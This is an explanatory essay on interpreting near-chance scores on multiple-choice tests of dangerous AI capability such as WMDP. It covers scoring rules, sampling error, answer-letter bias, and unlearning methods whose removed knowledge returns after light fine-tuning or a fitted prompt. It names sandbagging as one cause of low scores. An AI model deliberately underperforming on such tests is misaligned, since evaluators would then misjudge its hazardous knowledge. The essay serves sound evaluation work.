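# Interpreting near-chance scores in multiple-choice tests of dangerous AI capabilities

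## Chance levels, scoring rules and sampling error

AI developers, independent evaluators and governments use multiple-choice tests of dangerous capabilities to find out whether an AI model has knowledge that could help someone do serious harm, for example by building a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid's computers. Each question comes with a short list of possible answers, so software can mark thousands of questions without human judges. A model that knows nothing still gets some answers right by guessing. The chance level is the expected score of a respondent who picks each option with equal probability. It is 1/k for a question with k options, or 25 percent on the usual four-option test.

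A model can score near chance even when it has considerable hazardous knowledge. Evaluators therefore cannot always safely treat such a score as reassuring evidence of ignorance, though they often do. This problem seldom arises when the strongest public models take public biology tests, because most of them score far above chance. It arises with models whose developers have removed or withheld hazardous knowledge, small models that researchers use to forecast larger ones, very hard new tests, and models that decline to answer or underperform on purpose.

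### The WMDP benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a widely used test of this kind. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to give researchers a public measure of hazardous knowledge at a time when most such tests were private. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the current one has 3,668, each with four options. The current version has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*).

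The questions are a proxy because a public list of questions about how to make a weapon would be dangerous. The writers instead chose knowledge that comes before, is closely related to or forms part of the sensitive material. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. When Li and colleagues ran two models on the withheld questions, each scored about as well as on the public ones, which is some evidence that scores on the proxy reflect knowledge of the sensitive material.

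They also concluded that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan, but that models with a low score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". The claim about low scores holds only if a low score reliably indicates missing knowledge, and that depends first on how the evaluator turns a model's output into a score.

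### Three ways to score one question

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) includes a harmless question in the same format, taken from a set of school science questions. It is about the main material of Earth's core, and the options are A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma and D. quartz.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Letter scoring uses only the first step. The evaluator shows the question and its four lettered options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and records whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability of coming next. Li and colleagues score WMDP this way. The method records a letter even when the model is unlikely to write one. For example, suppose the correct answer is B, and the model gives B a probability of 20 percent, the other letters 5 percent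 each, and words such as "The" the remaining 65 percent. The software marks the answer correct.

Answer-text scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option's full text, ignoring the letters, and picks the most probable option. For example, the evaluator appends "basalt" to the question and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, then does the same for "iron", "magma" and "quartz". In the most common form, cloze scoring, the prompt leaves out the list of options. A hybrid form includes the options without letters.

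Log-probability scores need a correction for answer length, because every extra token lowers the total. If a 4-character answer has a log-probability of −6 and a 24-character answer has −18, the short answer has the higher total, but the long one has the higher score per character (−0.75 against −1.5). *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a further correction, which subtracts the log-probability that the answer would have without the question, so that common phrases don't score higher just because they are common. Cloze scoring is unsuitable for some questions, such as those with "All of the above" as an answer, because the model does not see the other options. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found 1,076 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions suitable for cloze scoring.

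The remaining approach is to let the model write a reply and then extract the answer with a simple text search or a second model. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a version of the test in a UK government library of AI evaluations, instructs the model to reply with only the word "ANSWER" and a letter. Letting the model write a reply comes closest to ordinary use, but it also allows the problems that occur there, such as replies that ramble, break the format or decline to answer.

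The three rules can give the same model very different scores, for reasons that have little to do with the subject of the test. One reason is that answering by letter is a separate skill. The model has to consider four options, choose one and match it to its letter, which small or lightly trained models often cannot do. Gu and colleagues ran 15 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions. The eight weakest scored near chance by letter but above chance by cloze scoring, so they had some of the knowledge but could not show it by letter. Strong models scored higher by letter. Meta's Llama3-70B, for example, scored 93.7 percent by letter and 69.0 percent by cloze. The same researchers followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training on MMLU, a four-option test of 57 academic and professional subjects. Its letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens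 of training text, while its cloze score was already informative.

Another reason is that the first token may not be an answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chat model may be about to write "I believe the answer is A", in which case the probabilities of the four letters as first tokens may not reflect the answer it would give. The letter A is also an English word, so a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" counts as an A. Comparing the four letters often works anyway. Llama-3.1-8B had a letter as its most probable first token on only 9.5 percent of MMLU questions, yet scored 63.1 percent when the researchers compared the four letters alone. Google's Gemma-2-9B scored only 33.9 percent on MMLU by this plain letter scoring, but 70.2 percent once the prompt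 included a request to answer only with one of the options, and 72.1 percent when the researchers also wrote the opening words of its reply. An evaluator who ran only the plain version would have concluded that Gemma-2-9B was slightly better than guessing.

The added request lowered the scores of some other models, including Mistral-Nemo-12B (from 65.1 to 58.1 percent), so it is not a fixed remedy. Free replies are not always the fairest measure either. On three tests that Cappelletti and colleagues examined closely, letter scoring with a prewritten opening often did better than free replies that a second model had to interpret.

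The choice of scoring rule can reverse a comparison between models. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian-language models under two defensible set-ups and got largely opposite rankings, with a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 is a complete reversal. The set-ups also differed in other ways, including how they averaged across tasks, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the scoring rule alone. Their wider experiments give direct evidence about the rule, judging set-ups by whether scores rose steadily with training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. Among models of 2 billion parameters, cloze scoring won 76 percent of its head-to-head comparisons on these criteria and letter scoring won 20 percent. Among three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61 and 38 percent. So a near-chance letter score is weak evidence that a small model lacks a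 capability until someone has also tried cloze scoring.

### The know-or-guess formula

Even a perfectly suited scoring rule leaves the guesses in the score. The usual way to take them out is to assume that the model either knows an answer or guesses uniformly among the options. "Knows" is shorthand here for reliably giving the right answer. If a is the known fraction, the share of questions that the model can answer without guessing, then it gets all of those right and 1/k of the rest:

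accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k

Solving for a gives

a = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, the known fraction is (4 × accuracy − 1)/3. Scores of 25, 32.5 and 40 percent correspond to known fractions of 0, 10 and 20 percent. Gemma-2-9B's two MMLU scores of 33.9 and 70.2 percent become known fractions of 12 and 60 percent. Qian and colleagues use the same expression to put tests with different chance levels on one scale, but they set negative values to zero. This is convenient for averaging but discards any information in a score below chance, which matters for models that underperform on purpose.

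Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked the formula directly in *ArchitectureIQ*, using a test unrelated to weapons. Each question describes a small artificial dataset and several recipes for training a neural network on it, and the respondent predicts which recipe will work best. The researchers rebuilt their questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 options and fitted the curve a + (1 − a)/k to the scores of four models. R-squared (the share of the variation in scores that the curve accounts for) was at least 0.94 for all four. The researchers suggest using a, rather than the raw score, to measure a model's judgement. By that measure, the best models, which score about 76 percent on three-option questions, know the answer to about 64 percent of them.

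The result is encouraging, but less so than the number makes it look, because the researchers included a one-option "question". Every model scores 100 percent on it, and the curve passes through that point whatever the value of a, so only four points per model are informative. The formula also hasn't yet been shown to hold as well for models close to chance, where there is little knowledge to fit and small departures from uniform guessing matter more.

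The formula misleads in one case from the same paper. Ren and colleagues built 25 pairs of questions with the same recipes but different datasets, chosen so that the best recipe differs between the two. A respondent that ignores the dataset can be right on at most one question in each pair, so it can score up to 50 percent, where chance is 33 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 48 percent, which the formula converts to a known fraction of 22 percent. But it picked the same recipe for both questions in every pair, and that recipe was right for one of the two datasets nearly every time. It never got both questions right, whereas a random guesser would do so in about one pair in nine.

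The formula also fails when a model has partial knowledge. A model that can rule out one wrong option on every question, and then guesses among the other three, scores 33 percent. The formula converts this to a known fraction of 11 percent, although the model doesn't know the answer to any question. Surface clues in the wording have a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues found that picking the longest option scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. The formula would give a known fraction of 28 percent, even though the rule requires no knowledge of biology.

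These errors all make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. For safety, the opposite error matters more, and a good test writer can cause it unintentionally, because wrong options are supposed to be tempting. Suppose a model knows 10 percent of the answers, picks a tempting wrong option on 30 percent of the questions, and guesses on the remaining 60 percent. With four options per question, it scores 10 + 60/4 = 25 percent, exactly chance. This happens on any four-option test when the model is misled three times as often as it knows the answer. A strong preference for one letter, or refusals that the software marks as wrong, can also hide knowledge. A computed known fraction of zero therefore means that the score gives no net evidence of knowledge. It means the model knows none of the answers only if the model guessed on every question it didn't know.

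### How much knowledge a small test can miss

Even if know-or-guess holds, the score still varies by chance. For a true accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At a true accuracy of 25 percent, it is 1.2 percentage points on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and 4.3 points on a 100-question test.

The standard error of 1.2 points estimates how much the score would vary if the test's writers had drawn different questions of the same kind. It does not measure variation between reruns, because with letter scoring a model will normally give the same answers every time. The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many WMDP biology questions come from published papers, however, and if several come from one paper, a model that has learned its contents will tend to get them all right. The true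 standard error is then larger than 1.2 points.

In a conventional significance test, a score counts as above chance if pure guessing would reach it no more than 5 percent of the time. On 100 four-option questions, that takes 33 correct answers. A model that can answer 10 percent of the questions without guessing, and guesses the rest, has an expected score of 32.5, so the evaluator will fail to detect its knowledge about half the time. At 5 percent, the evaluator will fail about four times in five. Detecting the knowledge four times in five takes about 220 questions at 10 percent and about 850 at 5 percent, since halving the percentage roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. With 1,273 questions, an evaluator would almost never miss a model at 10 percent.

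A report is more informative if it states how much knowledge is consistent with the score. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit on accuracy is the score plus 1.645 standard errors, and the know-or-guess formula converts it into an upper limit on the known fraction. For a score exactly at chance on n questions with k options each, the limit on the known fraction is 1.645 divided by the square root of n(k − 1).

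| Test, with a score of exactly 25 percent | Questions | Standard error (points) | Upper limit on accuracy | Upper limit on known fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short test | 100 | 4.3 | 32.1% | 9.5% |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 2.1 | 28.5% | 4.7% |
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 1.2 | 27.0% | 2.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 1,987 | 1.0 | 26.6% | 2.1% |

These figures use the normal approximation, which slightly understates the limit for short tests. An exact binomial calculation gives a limit nearer 11 percent for 100 questions. Using ten plausible options instead of four also lowers the limit for 100 questions, from 9.5 to about 5.5 percent. Lengthening the test brings quickly diminishing returns, and a limit of 1 percent with four options would take about 9,000 questions.

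### Failing to reject chance and showing equivalence to it

A score that is "not significantly different from chance" does not show that a model is ignorant, though reports often treat it that way. For example, a model that gets 31 of 100 questions right falls short of the 33 needed for significance, so the evaluator cannot reject guessing. But the upper limit on its accuracy is 38.6 percent, which corresponds to a known fraction of 18 percent. The result is consistent with a model that knows nothing and with one that knows nearly a fifth of the material. Shorter tests produce "no significant difference" more easily, so treating that result as evidence of ignorance favors less informative tests.

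An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the model knows a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. For a near-chance score, it works as follows.

1. Before seeing any results, choose the smallest known fraction that would matter, say 5 percent.
2. Convert it into a score. With four options, 5 percent known gives an accuracy of 28.75 percent, a margin of 3.75 points above chance.
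3. Compute the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the model's accuracy.
4. Conclude that knowledge is below the margin only if that limit is under 28.75 percent.

A model passes on WMDP's biology questions if it scores below about 26.7 percent, which a model guessing at random would do about nine times in ten. With only 100 questions, the same standard would require a score of 21 percent or less. A model guessing at random would score that low only about one time in five, so a test that short would usually fail to clear even a model that knows nothing.

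The full procedure, called two one-sided tests, also requires the score to be no more than the margin below chance. The upper test matters more for detecting hidden knowledge, but a score well under 25 percent should not automatically pass, because avoiding the right answers that often may require knowledge of them.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, used both kinds of test to check whether prompt wording changes a model's accuracy on the American law school admission test, a subject unrelated to hazards. On 1,037 questions, none of eight models showed a significant difference across three prompts. When Ku tested for equivalence within 2 points, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine comparisons. Two small models, with accuracies of about 57 and 63 percent, passed none, because their scores varied too much to rule out a larger difference. The lack of a significant difference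 was therefore backed by evidence of equivalence for the first two models, but reflected insufficient evidence for the two small ones. Ku ran no equivalence tests on a second set of 77 questions, which was too small for a 2-point margin. On that set, one of the small models appeared to improve from 53 to 70 percent when the prompt changed, but the effect disappeared on the larger set.

The two kinds of test can also disagree in the other direction. A model that scores 27 percent on all 3,668 WMDP questions is significantly above chance, but the upper limit on its known fraction is 4.3 percent, which is inside a 5 percent margin. Both results are correct, because the model has some of the tested knowledge but less than the amount the evaluator had decided would matter.

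This makes the conclusion depend heavily on the margin, which cannot be chosen by statistics alone. Five percent of WMDP's biology questions is about 64 questions. Whether 64 known answers are harmless depends on which ones they are and what a user could do with them, which biologists and security specialists should judge. Evaluators should fix the margin in advance, because someone who has already seen an upper limit of 4.7 percent will find it easy to believe that 5 percent was always the sensible threshold.

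A long test and a carefully chosen margin account only for sampling error. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and if Gemma-2-9B's score of 33.9 percent came from all of them, the upper limit on the fraction it knew was about 13 percent. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the estimate of that fraction to 60 percent. A near-chance score on a hazardous-knowledge test therefore has several possible explanations, and a large sample can rule out only one of them. The model may not know the material. The test may have too few questions to distinguish a model that is guessing from one that knows a tenth of the answers. The model may favour one letter or one place in the list, so that its score mostly reflects how often the right answer is there. The test may require a format skill that the model lacks, or read its answer at the wrong moment. The model, or a filter around it, may be refusing to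 answer, with each refusal marked as an error. Or the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can.

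## Answer-position bias in ordinary models

A model that nobody has altered or told to underperform can still score near chance on material it partly knows, because it favours one answer letter. Answer-position bias is a preference for an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical. With heat at A, the model answered A. When the options were rotated so that each of the other three took a turn at A, it still answered A every time, so it was right in one of the four orderings. In the three it got wrong, it gave "heat" between 32 and 44 percent of the probability, and almost all the rest went to the option at A.

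If position bias makes a model choose the same letter on every question, and the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, the model scores 25 percent, even if it leans towards the text of the correct answer every time.

### Letters and places

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied 20 models. In tests of six of these models, they moved every right answer to the same letter. On MMLU, Meta's llama-30B scored 53.1 percent with the options in their original order, 68.2 percent with every right answer at A, and 41.2 percent with every right answer at D. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo ranged from 74.2 percent at C to 60.9 percent at D.

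These results don't show whether a model prefers the letter A or the first place in the list, since A always comes first. To separate the two, the researchers needed a measure of bias, so they computed the share of questions the model got right when the correct answer was at A, did the same for B, C and D, and took the standard deviation of the four shares. An unbiased model would have a standard deviation near zero. On MMLU, gpt-3.5-turbo had one of 5.5 percentage points.

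They then shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom and a preference for a letter was no longer tied to a position. The spread hardly changed, at 5.1 points, but it fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from the letters, and that the preference for positions is weaker and less regular.

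That conclusion fits gpt-3.5-turbo better than some of the other models. Removing the letters reduced llama-30B's spread only from 8.5 to 7.0, and it raised Llama-2-13B's from 7.5 to 9.6. The researchers also had to switch the open models from letter scoring to answer-text scoring, so the letters were not the only change. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) later tested three models on legal questions and found the opposite order of importance, describing the bias as "positional first and token-dependent second". The relative importance of position and letters probably varies by model and by test.

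The distinction between preferring a letter and preferring a position matters little to an evaluator explaining a near-chance score, as long as the letters stay in alphabetical order. Each letter then has a fixed place, so one correction can deal with both preferences. Asking the model to be fair does not correct them. When Zheng and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, its spread was 6.1 points, slightly worse than before.

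### How PriDe works

The correction that Zheng and colleagues proposed is called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of two things, rescaled so that the letters add up to 1:

observed(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × content(text shown at that letter)

The prior is the model's preference for an option letter, regardless of the text beside it. The content term is its preference for the text, and PriDe assumes this preference does not depend on the order of the options. The method estimates the prior and divides it out.

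1. Take a small sample of the test, such as 5 percent of the questions, and ask each one in all four rotations of its options, so that every text stands at every letter once.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the four rotations. The four texts contribute the same total to every letter, so any difference between the letters' averages comes from the prior. Convert the averages back to probabilities that add up to 1.
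3. Average these priors over the sampled questions.
4. Ask each remaining question once, in its original order. Divide each letter's probability by its prior and take the letter with the largest result.

The method needs no answer key, and with a 5 percent sample it takes only 1.15 times as much compute as an ordinary run. It does need the model's probability for each answer letter, which the interface for gpt-3.5-turbo didn't provide, so the researchers drew 100 answers to each question and used each letter's share of them instead.

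### A model that prefers every right answer and scores 25 percent

An invented example shows how much a letter preference can hide a model's preference for the right answer. Suppose a model's content preference on every question is 0.4 for the right text and 0.2 for each wrong text, and its letter prior is 0.6 for A and 0.133 for each of B, C and D.

If the correct answer is at B, the products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A, 0.133 × 0.4 = 0.053 for B, and 0.133 × 0.2 = 0.027 for each of C and D. Dividing each by their total, 0.227, gives the second row of this table.

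| Right text at | Probability of A | of B | of C | of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The model answers A in every row, so it scores 25 percent on a balanced key. The four rows are the four rotations of one question, so PriDe can estimate the prior from them. Averaging the logarithms in each column and converting back gives 0.578 for A and 0.128 for each other letter. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.6 and 0.133, the prior that the example started with. Dividing the second row by this prior gives 1.76 for B, the correct answer, and 0.88 for each other letter. The correct answer also has the highest value in the other three rows, so the score rises to 100 percent.

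Rotating the options can also recover the answers if the evaluator averages each answer text's probability over the four rotations. The right text averages (0.75 + 3 × 0.235)/4 = 0.36 and each wrong text 0.21, so the right text has the highest average on every question. Averaging accuracy instead leaves the score at 25 percent, because the model gets each question right in one rotation out of four. A majority vote doesn't help either, because the model picks each text once.

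The bias hides the answer here because the prior favours A over any other letter by 4.5 to 1, while the content term favours the right text by only 2 to 1. If the model preferred the right text by 5 to 1, it would answer every question correctly despite the same prior. Letter bias mainly hides knowledge that a model holds only weakly.

In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) found a real case in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They rounded its weights to take up fewer bits, which saves memory but damages the model if taken too far. On 1,200 questions from four general tests, the 4-bit version answered A 78 percent of the time. It scored 35.1 percent with one order per question and 47.8 percent when the researchers averaged each option's probability over four rotations, which raises the known fraction from 13 to 30 percent. When asked what would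 be most useful at home during a power failure, the model answered A in all four rotations, but on average it gave "flashlights and extra batteries" a probability of 0.38, against 0.24 for the next most likely option.

The 3-bit version of the same model answered A even more often, 87 percent of the time, but averaging raised its score only from 25.4 to 26.0 percent. It had a strong letter bias and almost no knowledge for the bias to hide. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a high rate of A answers alone whether a model knows more than its score suggests.

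### How large the bias is in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on eight newer models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They used about 14,000 MMLU questions in English and 1,425 in each of Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. They put the right answer to every question at A, then at B, then at C, then at D, and reported the gap between the highest and lowest of the four scores. The table gives the English gaps, in percentage points, for seven of the models.

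| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The smallest model had by far the largest gaps, but among the larger models the bias didn't shrink steadily with size. Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when answering directly. The largest gap in the table, 56.9 points, came from putting five solved examples in the prompt, a common practice that usually raises scores. The researchers suggest that examples can add bias, for instance if their correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters. An evaluator who adds examples to help a small model with the format could therefore make its letter bias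 much worse.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most of the models. In DeepSeek-V3.2, turning on the mode that reasons at length before answering reduced it further. Li, Li and colleagues call models that reason this way nearly immune, but that claim rests on two models from one developer, one of which had little bias to begin with.

Results in the other languages are less reassuring. Even with step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English but 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages. Random variation always pushes a best-minus-worst gap up, because the gap can't be negative, so gaps of one or two points may mean very little.

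Ok and colleagues tested three more recent OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions to compare the effect of reordering the options with that of repeating the question unchanged. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7 percent of questions when the order stayed the same and on 1.6 percent when it changed. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 6.2 and 6.7 percent. Only GPT-6 Luna clearly changed its answer more often after reordering, 21.0 percent of the time, compared with 16.8 percent when the order stayed the same. The researchers found no significant preference for any letter in any of the three models. If a large current model puts most of its answers on one letter in an English test, an evaluator should look for another explanation, such as an instruction to do badly.

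These reassuring results come from tests on which strong models answer most questions correctly, and position bias has little effect when a model is confident. Across the 41 open models and 12 tests in the main study by Ok and colleagues, the share of questions on which reordering changed the answer fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Within a test, the changes occurred mostly on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. A model near chance on a very hard test will have low confidence on most questions, so a small gap on MMLU doesn't guarantee a small gap there, and the evaluator has to measure the bias on the hard test itself.

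### Records that reveal the bias

The easiest record to keep is a count of how often the model chose each letter, next to how often each letter was right. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests how models behave in simulated nuclear crises, publishes such counts. In one part, with five options in random order, Claude chose A 22.1 percent of the time and each of the others between 18.8 and 20.0 percent. With 29,580 answers, the difference from an even 20 percent is highly statistically significant, but the size of the imbalance matters more, and this one is far too small to hide much knowledge.

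Breaking accuracy down by the position of the right answer shows how the preference affects the score. After Khan and colleagues rounded the Qwen model's weights to 4 bits, the gap in accuracy between its best and worst letters grew from 28 points to 76. An evaluator can usually compute this breakdown from a single run, if enough questions have the right answer at each letter. The breakdown doesn't show whether the cause is the letter itself or its place in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes this limitation in its own test, in which some models avoided D.

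Measuring agreement across orderings takes several runs, but it gives information about individual questions. A model that always answers A picks a different answer text in every rotation. A random guesser picks the same text in all four rotations on only 1 in 64 questions, on average. Low agreement is therefore consistent with both, but they can be distinguished by counting how often the model picks each letter.

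These records don't show whether the bias is masking a preference for the correct answers. The invented model and a model with the same letter prior but no content preference would both answer A every time, so their letter counts, accuracy by position and agreement would be identical. Only their answer probabilities would differ. An evaluator without access to those probabilities can draw each answer at random from the model's own distribution, as many chat interfaces do by default. On a balanced key, the invented model would then be right 36 percent of the time and the other 25 percent.

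The strictest use of agreement is to credit a model only with questions it gets right in every order of the options, which means 24 orders for a four-option question. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used this rule in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* because they wanted to remove biology knowledge from small models and first had to be confident that the knowledge was there. Google's gemma-2b-it answered 560 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions correctly, or 44.0 percent, but only 172, or 13.5 percent, under all 24 orders. The know-or-guess formula gives an estimated known fraction of 25 percent, or about 320 questions.

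The 172 questions are a conservative count. Pure guessing would essentially never get a question right in all 24 orderings, so even a few dozen such questions would show that a model with a score of 25 percent was not just guessing. But a count of zero would not show that a model lacked knowledge. The invented model prefers the right text on every question, yet it would be right in exactly 6 of the 24 orderings each time and get no credit.

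### Where the corrections fail

PriDe can reduce the visible bias without recovering the answers a model knows. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023, scored 24.7 percent on MMLU, and its accuracy by answer letter had a spread of 24.2 points. The two corrections reduced this spread about equally, to 4.2 points with PriDe and 4.3 with averaging probabilities over four rotations. But the score was 27.0 percent after PriDe and 33.3 percent after averaging, which correspond to known fractions of about 3 and 11 percent. On a five-option test of common sense, where chance is 20 percent, Falcon-7B scored 20.9 percent without correction, 20.4 with PriDe and 28.9 with averaging.

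A likely reason is that PriDe divides every question by the same average prior. In the invented example, the prior was the same on every question. If a model's letter preference varies between questions, the average is wrong for most questions, whereas averaging over rotations corrects each question separately. Ok and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in their wider set of models. PriDe made the letter counts more even but barely changed the share of questions on which reordering changed the answer. A prior estimated on one subject may also fit another poorly, and Zheng and colleagues saw slight losses of accuracy when the subjects were very different. For a hazardous-knowledge test, the sample used to estimate the prior should come from the test itself.

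Another method asks each question in one order and in the reverse order, then multiplies each answer's two probabilities. This means asking each question twice, rather than four times as with four rotations. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. A preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for both A and D. In the invented example, this method would raise the score to only 50 percent, because the model would still miss every right answer at B or C.

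Making answers more stable can also make more of them consistently wrong. In the experiments by Ok and colleagues, multiplying the two orders raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average, but also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation by 6.2 points. When the method turned a changeable answer into a stable wrong one, the model had usually chosen that wrong option most often beforehand.

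Averaging over four rotations is the safest of these methods for explaining a near-chance score. Some evaluators already rotate the options routinely, as Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) did in *SciHorizon-Gene* when they tested 27 models on questions about human genes. Rotations keep each option next to the same neighbours, so they don't test every effect of order. When Ok and colleagues compared different balanced sets of four orders, about one in ten questions with a stable answer in the rotations had an answer that changed in another set. Standard errors should also be based on 1,273 questions, even if each question is asked in four rotations.

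Reordering also has no effect on shortcut questions, which a model can answer from surface clues in the options. For example, the longest-option rule that O'Brien and colleagues tried on WMDP's biology questions picks the same option in all 24 orders. Some of the 172 questions credited to gemma-2b-it could be of this kind. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tested this by showing models only the options, without the questions. Scores averaged over all four positions of the right answer were within 2.2 percentage points of those from a single order, so reordering barely weakened the clues.

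## Unlearned models that score near 25 percent on WMDP

Unlike letter bias, which lowers a score by accident, unlearning deliberately alters a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The developer usually uses a forget set of text on the subject to remove and a retain set of harmless text whose contents the model should keep. Researchers then test the model on WMDP and a general benchmark such as MMLU. They usually report success if the WMDP score has fallen towards 25 percent and the MMLU score has barely changed, reasoning that a model without the knowledge would have to guess.

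### What RMU and NPO change

Li and colleagues introduced RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, in the same paper as WMDP. It acts on the model's internal representations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes to the next. At one chosen layer, training reduces two quantities:

forget term = ‖h(x) − c·u‖², for text x from the forget set

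retain term = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖², for text x from the retain set

Here h(x) is the model's current representation of the text, h₀(x) is the original model's, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far training pushes h(x) along u. The later layers therefore receive much the same meaningless signal for any hazardous biology text, and roughly what they received before for other text. Neither term requires the network to delete facts, so the weights that store them may survive but no longer receive the input that would normally trigger recall.

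NPO, or negative preference optimization, acts on the model's outputs instead. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, give its loss as

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability that the model now gives to a piece of target text, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a constant. The loss shrinks towards zero as p falls. An older method, gradient ascent, keeps pushing log p down at full strength without limit, which can wreck the whole model. NPO's push starts equally strong and then fades, though slowly. With β at 0.1, it still has two-thirds of its initial strength once the text has become a thousand times less probable. The loss penalises certain text but gives the model no guidance about what to write in its place.

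RMU can produce a score near 25 percent by scrambling the signal between a question and a stored fact, and NPO can do it by making all biology answers improbable. In both cases the fact may still be in the weights.

### Knowledge that came back

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues tested a model after RMU had supposedly removed its hazardous biology knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.4 percent before unlearning to 29.9 percent afterwards. Slight further training on five harmless examples from the retain set brought back nearly all the knowledge, raising the score to 62.4 percent.

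Even the 29.9 percent score was four standard errors above the 25 percent expected from chance. The know-or-guess formula converts it to a known fraction of 6.5 percent, with an upper limit of about 9 percent. After the five examples, the known fraction was 50 percent, compared with 53 percent before unlearning. An evaluator who had reported the upper limit would therefore have underestimated the known fraction by a factor of more than five. The model gained about 410 correct answers, far more than five examples could have contained.

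Feng and colleagues agree that this result points to weak unlearning, but they object to recovery tests in general, which they argue can teach a model answers it did not have. They used TOFU, a set of facts about 200 invented authors, to generate ten multiple-choice questions about each author. They then trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. One invented author's life gives no information about another's, so the training should not have helped. But the score on the held-out questions rose significantly, presumably because the questions share surface patterns that a model can learn from a sample. In a test of an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

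Some recovery tests use a specially fitted prompt and leave the weights alone. Łucki and colleagues raised an RMU model to nearly 55 percent on biology with a 100-token prompt fitted to fewer than ten examples. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, and that the correct letters for 55 percent of the questions would take about 1,430. The prompt could therefore, in principle, contain the answers. This argument is weak by itself, because fitting a prompt to fewer than ten questions cannot encode the answers to the other 1,260.

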